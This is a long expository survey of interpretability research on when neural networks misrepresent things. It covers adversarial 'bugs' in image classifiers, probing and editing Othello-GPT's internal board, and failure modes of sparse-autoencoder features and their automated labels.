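Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Ordinary alterations gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With alterations meant to fool only one network, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%. They call these "adversarial bugs" because each exploits a quirk of one trained network without adding or removing a cue that other networks use.

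They also told the two kinds apart by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the altered pictures, as they had done with normal pictures during training. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples still produced the intended wrong answer, compared with only 3.9% of the bugs. The network went back to the right answer for 85.7% of the bugs.

To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and measured how much their answers changed when a picture was altered. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between real pictures of the two classes. When the attack could shift each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of the successful alterations scored below 0.10. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Standard attacks thus seem to rely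 on real cues once they are strong enough to change those cues, though Crawford and colleagues expect many cases to fall between the two kinds.

### Patterns that people don't use

According to Boge, Buckner suggested in 2020 that cues which predict well but make no sense to people are either artefacts or real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. A network that responds to one of these real patterns may have picked up something true about cats that people have missed.

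The experiment with altered pictures doesn't show whether a cue has something to do with cats or is only a trace of how someone chose or shrank the photographs. The normal test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so either kind of cue would have helped. To distinguish them, researchers would need to repeat the test with cat pictures that other people had collected and processed differently. A cue that still worked on those pictures would be much more likely to have something to do with cats.

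Boge doubts that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. He compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. We would suspect a problem with the officer, not unusual concepts. This comparison suits the bugs, but it assumes that the change is small in every respect that matters. A tiny change in pixels can reverse a cue, as when the texture in the example goes from 0.3 to −0.2. For a network that uses the texture, this is more like the fugitive disguising himself as someone else than wearing a little make-up. Boge does take seriously the possibility that networks succeed in science by using patterns for which people have no concepts yet, and he worries that scientists would then be unable to understand the success.

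Buckner has also argued, as Shah does with the apple, that a short list of permitted answers makes networks look worse than they are. He cites experiments in which people could often predict the wrong label a network would choose for an adversarial picture. Boge replies that those experiments used only some kinds of adversarial example, and that people have no such insight into the rest.

### Mistakes and unexpected cues

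A cue can be present in an image and usually reliable, yet lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier calls a picture of a dog a cat after an invisible alteration. If the alteration added a texture that normally goes with cats, a unit that responds to it is correct if it represents the texture but mistaken if it represents cats. If the alteration exploited a bug instead, the image contains neither the texture nor a cat, so the unit is mistaken either way. The classifier is wrong in both cases because its task is to name the animal.

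Freiesleben says that in such cases the networks have failed to learn which cues matter most. Even if a panda's fur looks like a gibbon's to the classifier, it should go by the panda's shape. On this view, a network can detect the texture correctly and still err by giving it too much weight. Engineers can partly correct the weighting through adversarial training, which uses altered pictures with their true labels. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, with changes of up to 8 steps, this raised accuracy on altered pictures from 0.7% to 61.6%. But accuracy on normal pictures fell from 94.1% to 87.8%, which suggests that the cues the network learned to ignore had been helping it.

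It is harder to say whether units inside the network represent the cue or the animal. In normal training pictures the texture and the cat occur together, so the training history fits both descriptions equally well, as it does for a horse feature whose training set contained no cows at night. In the altered pictures with random labels, however, the invisible cue predicted the label well, while the visible animal had almost nothing to do with it. Training on them therefore shaped the new classifier's units to track the cue, with almost no pressure to track cats.

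Suppose we show both classifiers the altered dog and both answer "cat". The first learned to name animals from normal pictures, so its answer is wrong. The second gave the answer that its training rewarded for this kind of picture, and its units correctly detected what they learned to detect. If we then show the second classifier a normal cat and it answers "cat", people will call the answer correct, although its units are still responding to the texture.

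## The board inside a network that plays Othello

A photograph contains so many cues that it can be hard to tell which one a unit tracks. A board game is simpler because each square has only a few possible states, and the moves so far determine which one it is in. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network given only lists of moves represents the board.

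In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the move that placed it doesn't show its current colour.

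Othello-GPT, a small language model, was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "F5, D6, C3". It was given no information about the rules or the board. On new games, its most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another model trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. A model trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

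### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time in the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

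*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a probe might still have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board from a record of the moves. The probe's failure on the untrained network makes this less likely, because that network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses the board.

To test that, the team edited the board inside the model. Suppose C4 is empty, D4 and E4 hold the opponent's discs, and F4 holds a disc of the player whose turn it is. C4 is then a legal move. If F4 held an opponent's disc instead, C4 would trap nothing in that row, and might no longer be legal. The team changed the activations in small steps

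x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of activations, α sets the size of the step and L is the probe's loss for the board they wanted it to report. They did this in every layer from the fourth to the last, because the later layers partly restored the original board.

They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing and extra moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model was given the same list of moves with and without the edit, so the change in its predictions must have come from the edited activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this kind of result strong evidence that a model computes and uses a stand-in for the board.

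### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form, since only the more complex probes could recover it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes could also recover the board if they were trained on different categories. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were only about 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99.6% when the colours were replaced with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and those of the opponent.

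The old categories made a consistent feature look unreliable. Imagine a direction that is active whenever F4 is "mine", and an interpreter who has labelled it "black":

| Disc on F4 | Player to move | Activation | Label "black" | Label "mine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | active | fits | fits |
| black | white | inactive | apparent miss | fits |
| white | black | inactive | fits | fits |
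| white | white | active | apparent false alarm | fits |

For the same network, half of the results look like errors under the first label and none do under the second. A linear probe can't fix the first label by also using whose turn it is. If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. The probes with a hidden layer succeeded because they could compute the product.

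There are two reasons to prefer the label "mine" to "black". It applies to every square in the same way, without a list of exceptions, and it lets us state the rule for a legal move once for both players. Defining "mine" by colour does require an "or", since it means "black when black is to move, or white when white is to move". That doesn't make the label ad hoc, because defining "black" in terms of "mine" and "yours" would require an "or" too.

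Nanda and colleagues could also change an opponent's disc into the player's own in the network's representation of the board by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated this kind of edit and also found it almost perfectly effective.

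Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, but they don't think the network always determines which category we should use. Suppose a unit in a model of physics equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. The two descriptions always agree on whether an activation is correct, so the choice matters little. "Black" and "mine" disagree half of the time, and in those cases we can use the interventions to determine which description is better.

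### Moves that fit a wrong board

Some errors remain under the better labels, "mine" and "yours". These labels can be translated into colours if we know whose turn it is, so a square that the model represents wrongly under one set of labels is also wrong under the other. Suppose F4 holds an opponent's disc but the model represents it as "mine". A move to C4 would then seem to trap the discs on D4 and E4, so the model predicts C4, which is illegal on the real board but legal on the one it represents.

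This would be strong evidence of a mistake by the network's own standard. The later layers treat the activation for F4 as they do in thousands of other positions where the player does have a disc there. They apply the rules correctly, and the result is wrong only because the disc isn't there. Training also made legality the standard for the move itself, because every game in the training set was legal and any probability the model gave to an illegal move raised its training loss.

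Relabeling the activation "mine, or yours in positions like this one" would make it true, but would move the error to the later layers, which treat it as an ordinary "mine". We would then have to explain why that treatment is right everywhere else. If the predicted move were also illegal on the represented board, we would have more reason to suspect that the network misapplied the rules or that the probe misread the board.

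When researchers edit the model's represented board so that it no longer matches the game so far, the predicted moves fit the edited board almost perfectly. These edits don't show where the model's own illegal moves come from. Such moves are rare, but they become more likely as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because their figure covers whole games and counts only the most probable move.

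Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves by the rule they break. Some place a disc on an occupied square, some trap no opposing discs, and some would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Moves of the last kind are legal on a board with every "mine" and "yours" swapped, so we would expect them if the model had represented the wrong player as having the turn. But a model could also produce such a move for other reasons. To identify the cause, researchers would have to read the represented board just before each illegal move, check whether the move is legal on that board, and see whether correcting the board stops the model from making the move.

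Late in the game, the model can also predict legal moves when its internal board is wrong. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer in which probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest in which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were often all legal in an earlier layer than the one where the board became correct, and in a growing share of positions the board was not fully correct in any layer. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. They suggest that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But the model still uses its internal board at this stage, since editing it after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

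Correcting a wrong square in these positions may therefore leave the moves unchanged, as with the unused side streets on the map of Toronto. The model could still have misrepresented the square, as long as the same direction affects the moves in other positions. The error may also come from the probe, which is less accurate late in the game.

### Evidence from streets and chess

The best evidence about errors that arise on their own comes from networks that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and turns so far. The map they reconstructed from one network's routes looked nothing like Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network and found that its internal map was very accurate. However, its representation of the taxi's position on that map could become wrong,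 especially late in a long trip when the destination was still far away.

To test what happens when the network loses track of its location, researchers pushed its activations towards a wrong intersection in 400 cases where it had been performing well. With the strongest push, its most probable turn became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of these turns were legal at the wrong intersection. A push in a random direction made the most probable turn illegal in only 12% of cases.

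They also studied 1,681 illegal turns that the network made without any push. In about a quarter of them, the most active intersection feature was for a wrong intersection whose direction partly overlapped with that of the right one. Removing this signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%. In another 29%, the most active feature was wrong and had little in common with the right one, and removing it cut the probability by 34%. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout the trips raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. By Harding's test, many of these errors involved a misrepresented position.

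It is less certain whether a particular turn fits a wrong position, because many turns are legal at many intersections. In a further 24% of the illegal turns, the correct intersection was the most active, but others were active too. The most active of the others allowed the illegal turn in 55% of these cases, compared with 32% for a randomly chosen intersection. Any similar test in Othello would need such a baseline. The network also often made a legal turn while representing the wrong intersection, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. A correct output therefore doesn't show that the network represented its position correctly.

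In chess, by contrast, most of the illegal moves that models made didn't fit the board decoded by a probe. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and had each play against an opponent that chose legal moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. They then measured the share of each model's illegal moves that were legal on the decoded board. This share ranged from 2% to 58%, and it was below 20% for all 12 models trained on at least 8 million games. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but only this reading fits its argument.)

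Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes decode plays little part in most of the chess models' predictions. But they probed only the last layer, where a model may have finished using the board and begun turning it into a prediction. Li and colleagues, by contrast, edited Othello-GPT from the middle layers onwards. A probe on an earlier layer of the chess models might find a board that fits the illegal moves better. Until someone tries this, the chess results are a good reason not to assume that an illegal move comes from a wrong board.

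### Many local rules

Othello-GPT may track the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than with a single procedure. Researchers who examined the model's internals in 2024 found evidence of such rules. When a player puts a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved has probably captured discs there. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Balogh and Jelasity cite this work as showing that the model's representation of the world is fragmented.

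The network's predictions of legal moves seem to depend on local rules as well. The 2024 researchers found units that each respond to a few disc patterns that make a particular move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe what individual units respond to, but it still accepts a two-step account in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

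The challenge undermines the claim that the model has one unified map, but not the claim that it represents the squares, because none of Harding's three criteria depends on how many rules produced an activation. A weather map can combine reports from hundreds of stations with different instruments and still represent the weather. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, which suggests that the later layers can use new combinations of squares, rather than only recognising whole boards from training.

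A unified map would also require the model to treat the same board the same way however the players reached it, and the championship model doesn't. As Cao and colleagues report, Vafa and colleagues found that it may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not have these problems. The claim that the championship model represents individual squares is also weaker, since even the best non-linear probes misread 9.4% of its squares.

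A network can, however, behave inconsistently even when its map is consistent. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. In 94 pairs, the network produced a continuation after one route but gave that continuation a very low probability after the other. In every pair, though, it represented the shared intersection correctly at the end of both routes, and the problem arose later in the trip.

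Local rules make it harder to say when the network has made a mistake. If the rule for A4 wrongly pushes C4 towards "yours" in an early layer, and a later layer corrects this before anything uses it, the early activation is better seen as provisional evidence, like a weak activation of a curve detector. It becomes a misrepresentation if it remains when the units that respond to legal patterns use the board state. Different layers can hold different values for the same square, so any claim that the network had the wrong board should name the layer.

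Separate records can also contradict each other. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for each square that indicates whether the last move flipped its disc. Removing this signal often made the model predict moves as if the flip hadn't happened. By that standard, its predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the intervention. A disc that the opponent has just flipped must be "yours", so if the model represented D4 as both "just flipped" and "mine", at least one label would be false. Researchers who had established both labels in other positions could tell this without looking at the real board.

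## Dictionary features that fail to activate or activate too widely

Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so researchers knew which properties to look for inside Othello-GPT. Nobody has a similar list of properties for a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features in such a model, then ask another language model to label them. If a candidate feature is inactive where its label applies, or active where it doesn't, the network may have made a mistake, the label may be wrong, or the autoencoder may describe the network badly.

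### How latents get their activations and labels

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to rebuild the layer's activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ)
â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here a is the layer's list of activations, and wᵢ · a is a weighted sum of them. The number bᵢ works as a threshold, dᵢ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, c is a constant list of numbers, and â is the rebuilt version of a. Training adjusts the weights, thresholds and directions to lower

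loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction usually has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making directions longer and activations smaller. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents.

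Suppose a layer has two units, one that activates when a word starts with S and one that activates when the word is "short". The word "snake" produces the activations (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild both exactly. For "short", both latents have an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ.

Real dictionaries are too large to label by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and used a typical method to label a sample of the latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked it to describe what the texts had in common. They gave this description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 texts that activated the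 latent and 50 random ones that didn't, and asked which were which. The label's score was the share of correct answers. This procedure doesn't test what Gemma's later layers do with the latent's direction.

### A missing S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that latent 6510 in Gemma-2-2B was active for most words starting with S but not for "short". The model could spell "short", and a linear probe on its activations detected that the word starts with S.

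Another latent, number 1085, was active for "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. When the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect was negligible, which showed that the part of the latent pointing in that direction had been carrying the first letter.

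Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the layer with two units shows why training produces it. Suppose we turn the second latent's direction from (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71):

| Second latent's direction | Activations for "snake" | Activations for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words exactly, but the second has a lower loss. With encoder weights of (1, −1), its first latent has an activation of 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". This works only because "short" always starts with S. If the second unit were sometimes active alone, the direction (0.71, 0.71) couldn't rebuild (0, 1). In a simulation with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but produced absorption when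 one occurred only together with another.

The error here is in the dictionary, not in Gemma's representation of the first letter of "short". The probe could read the letter, the model could spell the word, and the intervention showed which latent carried the information. If the probe had failed and the model had misspelled the word, the inactive latent might have reflected an error in the model.

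The right label for latent 6510 is less clear. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" predicts its activations better than "starts with S", but whenever the latent is active, it adds the direction for "starts with S". The encoder and decoder therefore support different labels, much as the frog's eye and tongue do.

To find out how common absorption is, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly although every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted a word if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed partly in the probe's direction:

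absorption rate = words counted / words starting with the letter that the probe recognised

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores words for which the main latent is only weakly active or several latents share the information. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting word co-occurrence patterns during the autoencoder's training reduced absorption. The language models stayed the same, which is further evidence that the dictionary causes the problem.

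The penalty can also make specific latents disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case in which latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one for "fruit". They assume a penalty of λ for each active latent. If k fruits are active at once, separate latents cost kλ. A single latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, where α measures how much each fruit differs from the shared direction. The costs are equal when

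λ = α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the single latent has a lower loss, even if the network clearly distinguishes all three fruits. So a latent that responds equally to apples and pears is poor evidence that the network fails to distinguish them.

Latents can also miss cases for reasons other than absorption. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such misses without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't explain them. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and checked how many of those also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People compared 62 of the new texts that didn't activate the latent with the originals and rated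 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

This test separates a bad label from an unreliable latent, but doesn't show whether the dictionary or the network is responsible for the failure. Researchers could train a probe for the same property and run it on the texts where the latent failed. If the probe succeeds, and the model's answers depend on the direction it uses, then the network represented the property and the dictionary didn't capture it.

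### One latent or several

A larger dictionary often has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols, that a larger dictionary split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a probe on the best single latent for a property, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improves the probe, they treat the latents as parts of a split.

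The lowercase latent is inactive for "Louise". The label "starts with L" would be too broad for this latent, but neither the network nor the dictionary has failed. In splitting, unlike in absorption, the parts have clear boundaries and together cover all the cases.

A split can still hide what the network uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by removing what the three latents' directions share in one run, and only the differences between them in another. If the model's predictions changed mainly in the first run, the network would be using the general category that the dictionary had split.

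Larger dictionaries can also combine properties that the network keeps separate. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, could describe it with two active latents per object. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one. They found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

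The size of the dictionary therefore affects how we describe an error. Suppose the network mistakes a blue rectangle for a blue square. With six latents, "blue" is right and "square" is wrong. With nine, the only active latent is "blue square", which is wrong even though the colour is right. The network's activations are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to vary the colour and the shape separately to find out whether the network treats them as two properties.

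Smaller dictionaries don't solve the problem either. When Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some of those latents improved the reconstruction by supplying information the smaller dictionary had missed. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units.

### Latents that ignore word senses

The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A latent that is active for both might suggest that the network has confused the two, or that the latent represents two unrelated concepts. In April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, proposed that many such latents respond to the word itself. They compared a latent's activations for two senses of a word using Cohen's d:

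d = |average for sense A − average for sense B| / standard deviation

Ait Hou and Hwa call a latent sense-blind if it is active for both senses of a word and d, the difference between its average activations for the two senses divided by the standard deviation, is below 0.5. For example, if a latent averages 4.0 when "bank" means a lender and 4.3 when it means a riverbank, with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.3. In dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the latents that were active for ambiguous words were sense-blind, depending on the layer. Quadrupling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary made little difference.

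Their most striking example is latent 5132 in a GPT-2 dictionary, which was sense-blind for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". Its label on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels, was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". This is clearly wrong, since the latent was active for 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes the form of words, but this is also doubtful, because a latent that is active for nearly half of all inputs hardly picks out any particular word. An intervention might show that it has a general role, or that the network doesn't use it at all.

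Their explanation is more convincing for a latent that responds mainly to "bank". If the latent represents the word, it should be active for both senses. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right. When it reaches "bank" in "The bank was muddy", it has not yet processed "muddy", the word that indicates which kind of bank is meant, so leaving the sense open at that point is not a confusion.

The network may represent a word's sense elsewhere. Probes on the GPT-2 neurons that best separated the senses identified the correct sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for probes on sense-blind neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of the sense-selective neurons with their averages, the model's accuracy at telling senses apart fell 8 percentage points from 73%. Doing the same to an equal number of sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point.

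If a feature responds to a word in several senses and its label names only one of them, the error is in the label. Researchers can check whether the feature tracks the word or a meaning by changing one at a time, for example by replacing "bank" with "lender" to change the word but keep the meaning. If the model really confuses two senses, its output should also be affected. If a story about a grassy bank led the model to predict words about loans, and correcting the sense in its activations fixed the prediction, this would count as a misrepresentation under Harding's test.

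### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Whether a bad label gets a bad score depends on how researchers calculate the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that is active for pets. They test it on six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Activating pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
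|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

If a feature activates on pictures of pets, the label "animal" is too broad, but checking only the activating pictures won't reveal this, because they all show animals. The label "dog" is too narrow, but checking only pictures of dogs won't reveal that either, because the feature activates on them all. The right label has the greatest overlap with the feature, measured as the number of pictures that both activate the feature and fit the label, divided by the number that do either.

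In June 2025 the team turned this idea into two sanity checks. They started with a correct label and the list of inputs it fits. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tried, five passed:

- correlation between the label and the activation
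- cosine similarity, a related measure that doesn't subtract the averages
- the F1 score, which combines the two middle columns of the table
- the overlap
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the same two quantities across all activation thresholds.

Many popular measures failed, often because they work poorly for rare properties. Suppose a latent activates only on texts about dogs, which are 1 in every 1,000, and its label is "animals". Another 20 in every 1,000 texts mention other animals. If researchers test the label on 50 activating texts and 50 random others, as Korznikov and colleagues did, it will correctly classify all of the first group and about 49 of the second, for a score of 99%. But only 1 in 21 texts about animals activates the latent, so the overlap between animal texts and activating texts is 0.05. Even correlation failed the extra-labels test when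 Oikarinen and colleagues took half of the inputs from those that activated a unit most strongly.

Random testing can fail to show that a label is too narrow. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of a text collection. A random sample would probably contain neither, so it wouldn't show that the label "Socrates" was incomplete. They also evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation tended to be harder to interpret. An average that counts every latent equally therefore overstates how interpretable a dictionary is.

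The text-generation test by Tian and colleagues can help distinguish a bad label from a bad latent. If texts that resemble the activating examples activate the latent but texts that merely fit the label don't, the label is too broad. If neither kind activates it, the latent is unreliable.

Even the measures that passed have the disjunction problem, because they give a higher score to a label that better predicts activations. The "horse" feature activated for 90 of 100 horses and 30 of 50 cows at night, so its overlap is 90/130, or 0.69, with the label "horse" and 120/150, or 0.80, with "horse or cow at night".

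### Latents in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of those models. They then labelled and scored the latents automatically. In many cases the scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

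The latents in the random networks usually responded to one or a few words. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent's strongest activations were all for the word "papers". Another latent's were for "trainers", and its automatic label began with "nouns denoting people who train others", although one of the texts that activated it was about sports shoes. The network produced similar activations for the same word whatever it meant, so the error was in the labelling model's description.

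Random weights can preserve such differences between words, because each word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. When Heap and colleagues replaced those lists with new random numbers at every occurrence, the labels scored close to chance. So the scores reflect real structure in the activations, but that structure needn't come from training.

The control shows that a high average score isn't evidence of a learned feature. The "papers" latent carries information about the word, but the untrained network has no working output that could use that information, and training hasn't given the latent a function. So on most theories in this debate, the latent doesn't represent anything.

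Heap and colleagues note that the control does not show that latents in trained networks are meaningless. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but not of the random ones, as we would expect if later latents in trained networks respond to more abstract properties. Some latents in the trained networks were active for many different words and still had labels that predicted their activations well. Researchers who want evidence of learning should look for latents like these, then test their effect on the output.

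Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite control, with a trained network and a partly random autoencoder. Their dictionaries scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a property, such as a news story's topic, from a single latent. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

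These results are slightly less damaging than they sound, because the version that came closest to ordinary dictionaries could still learn. Its encoder was free to train, and each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from a random starting point. Fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score to about 0.6. That is still high for random directions, so success at editing can't establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

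In a further test, the team built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others, so they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

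### The strong feature hypothesis

The search for the right dictionary assumes that one exists. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of this assumption. The weak version, which Smith thinks the evidence supports, is that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong version is that they represent everything this way. Researchers often add that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and this added claim are both true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe a network. Smith notes in a comment that either could be true without the other.

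One of Smith's objections is that it isn't clear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of many breeds, and a dictionary can always divide its concepts further. In the extreme case, it could have a separate latent for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

Some variables may also have no meaning outside the network. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the texts that activated it would seem unrelated to anyone who didn't understand the computation. An automatic labeller might call it polysemantic or give it a label with many exceptions, even though every activation was correct.

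A system may also contain knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. It could move knights correctly in chess through many small habits, without an internal state that represents the rule. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move after searching through many continuations, and no single activation has to contain the reason for the choice. A catalogue of features would leave out this kind of knowledge.

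These arguments show how a network could fail to fit the strong hypothesis, but not that language models fail to fit it. Absorption and splitting don't settle the question either, because they are faults of dictionaries. A network could have a neat set of units that current autoencoders fail to find. But the hypothesis becomes harder to test if its defenders can always attribute contrary evidence to faults in the dictionary.

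Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doesn't think the strong hypothesis has to be true for sparse autoencoders to be useful. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Zhang and Wang treat a dictionary as a coordinate system that researchers build to make explanations understandable. On this view, a latent can help someone find a harmful request or change a model's answer even if the network has no unit that matches it.

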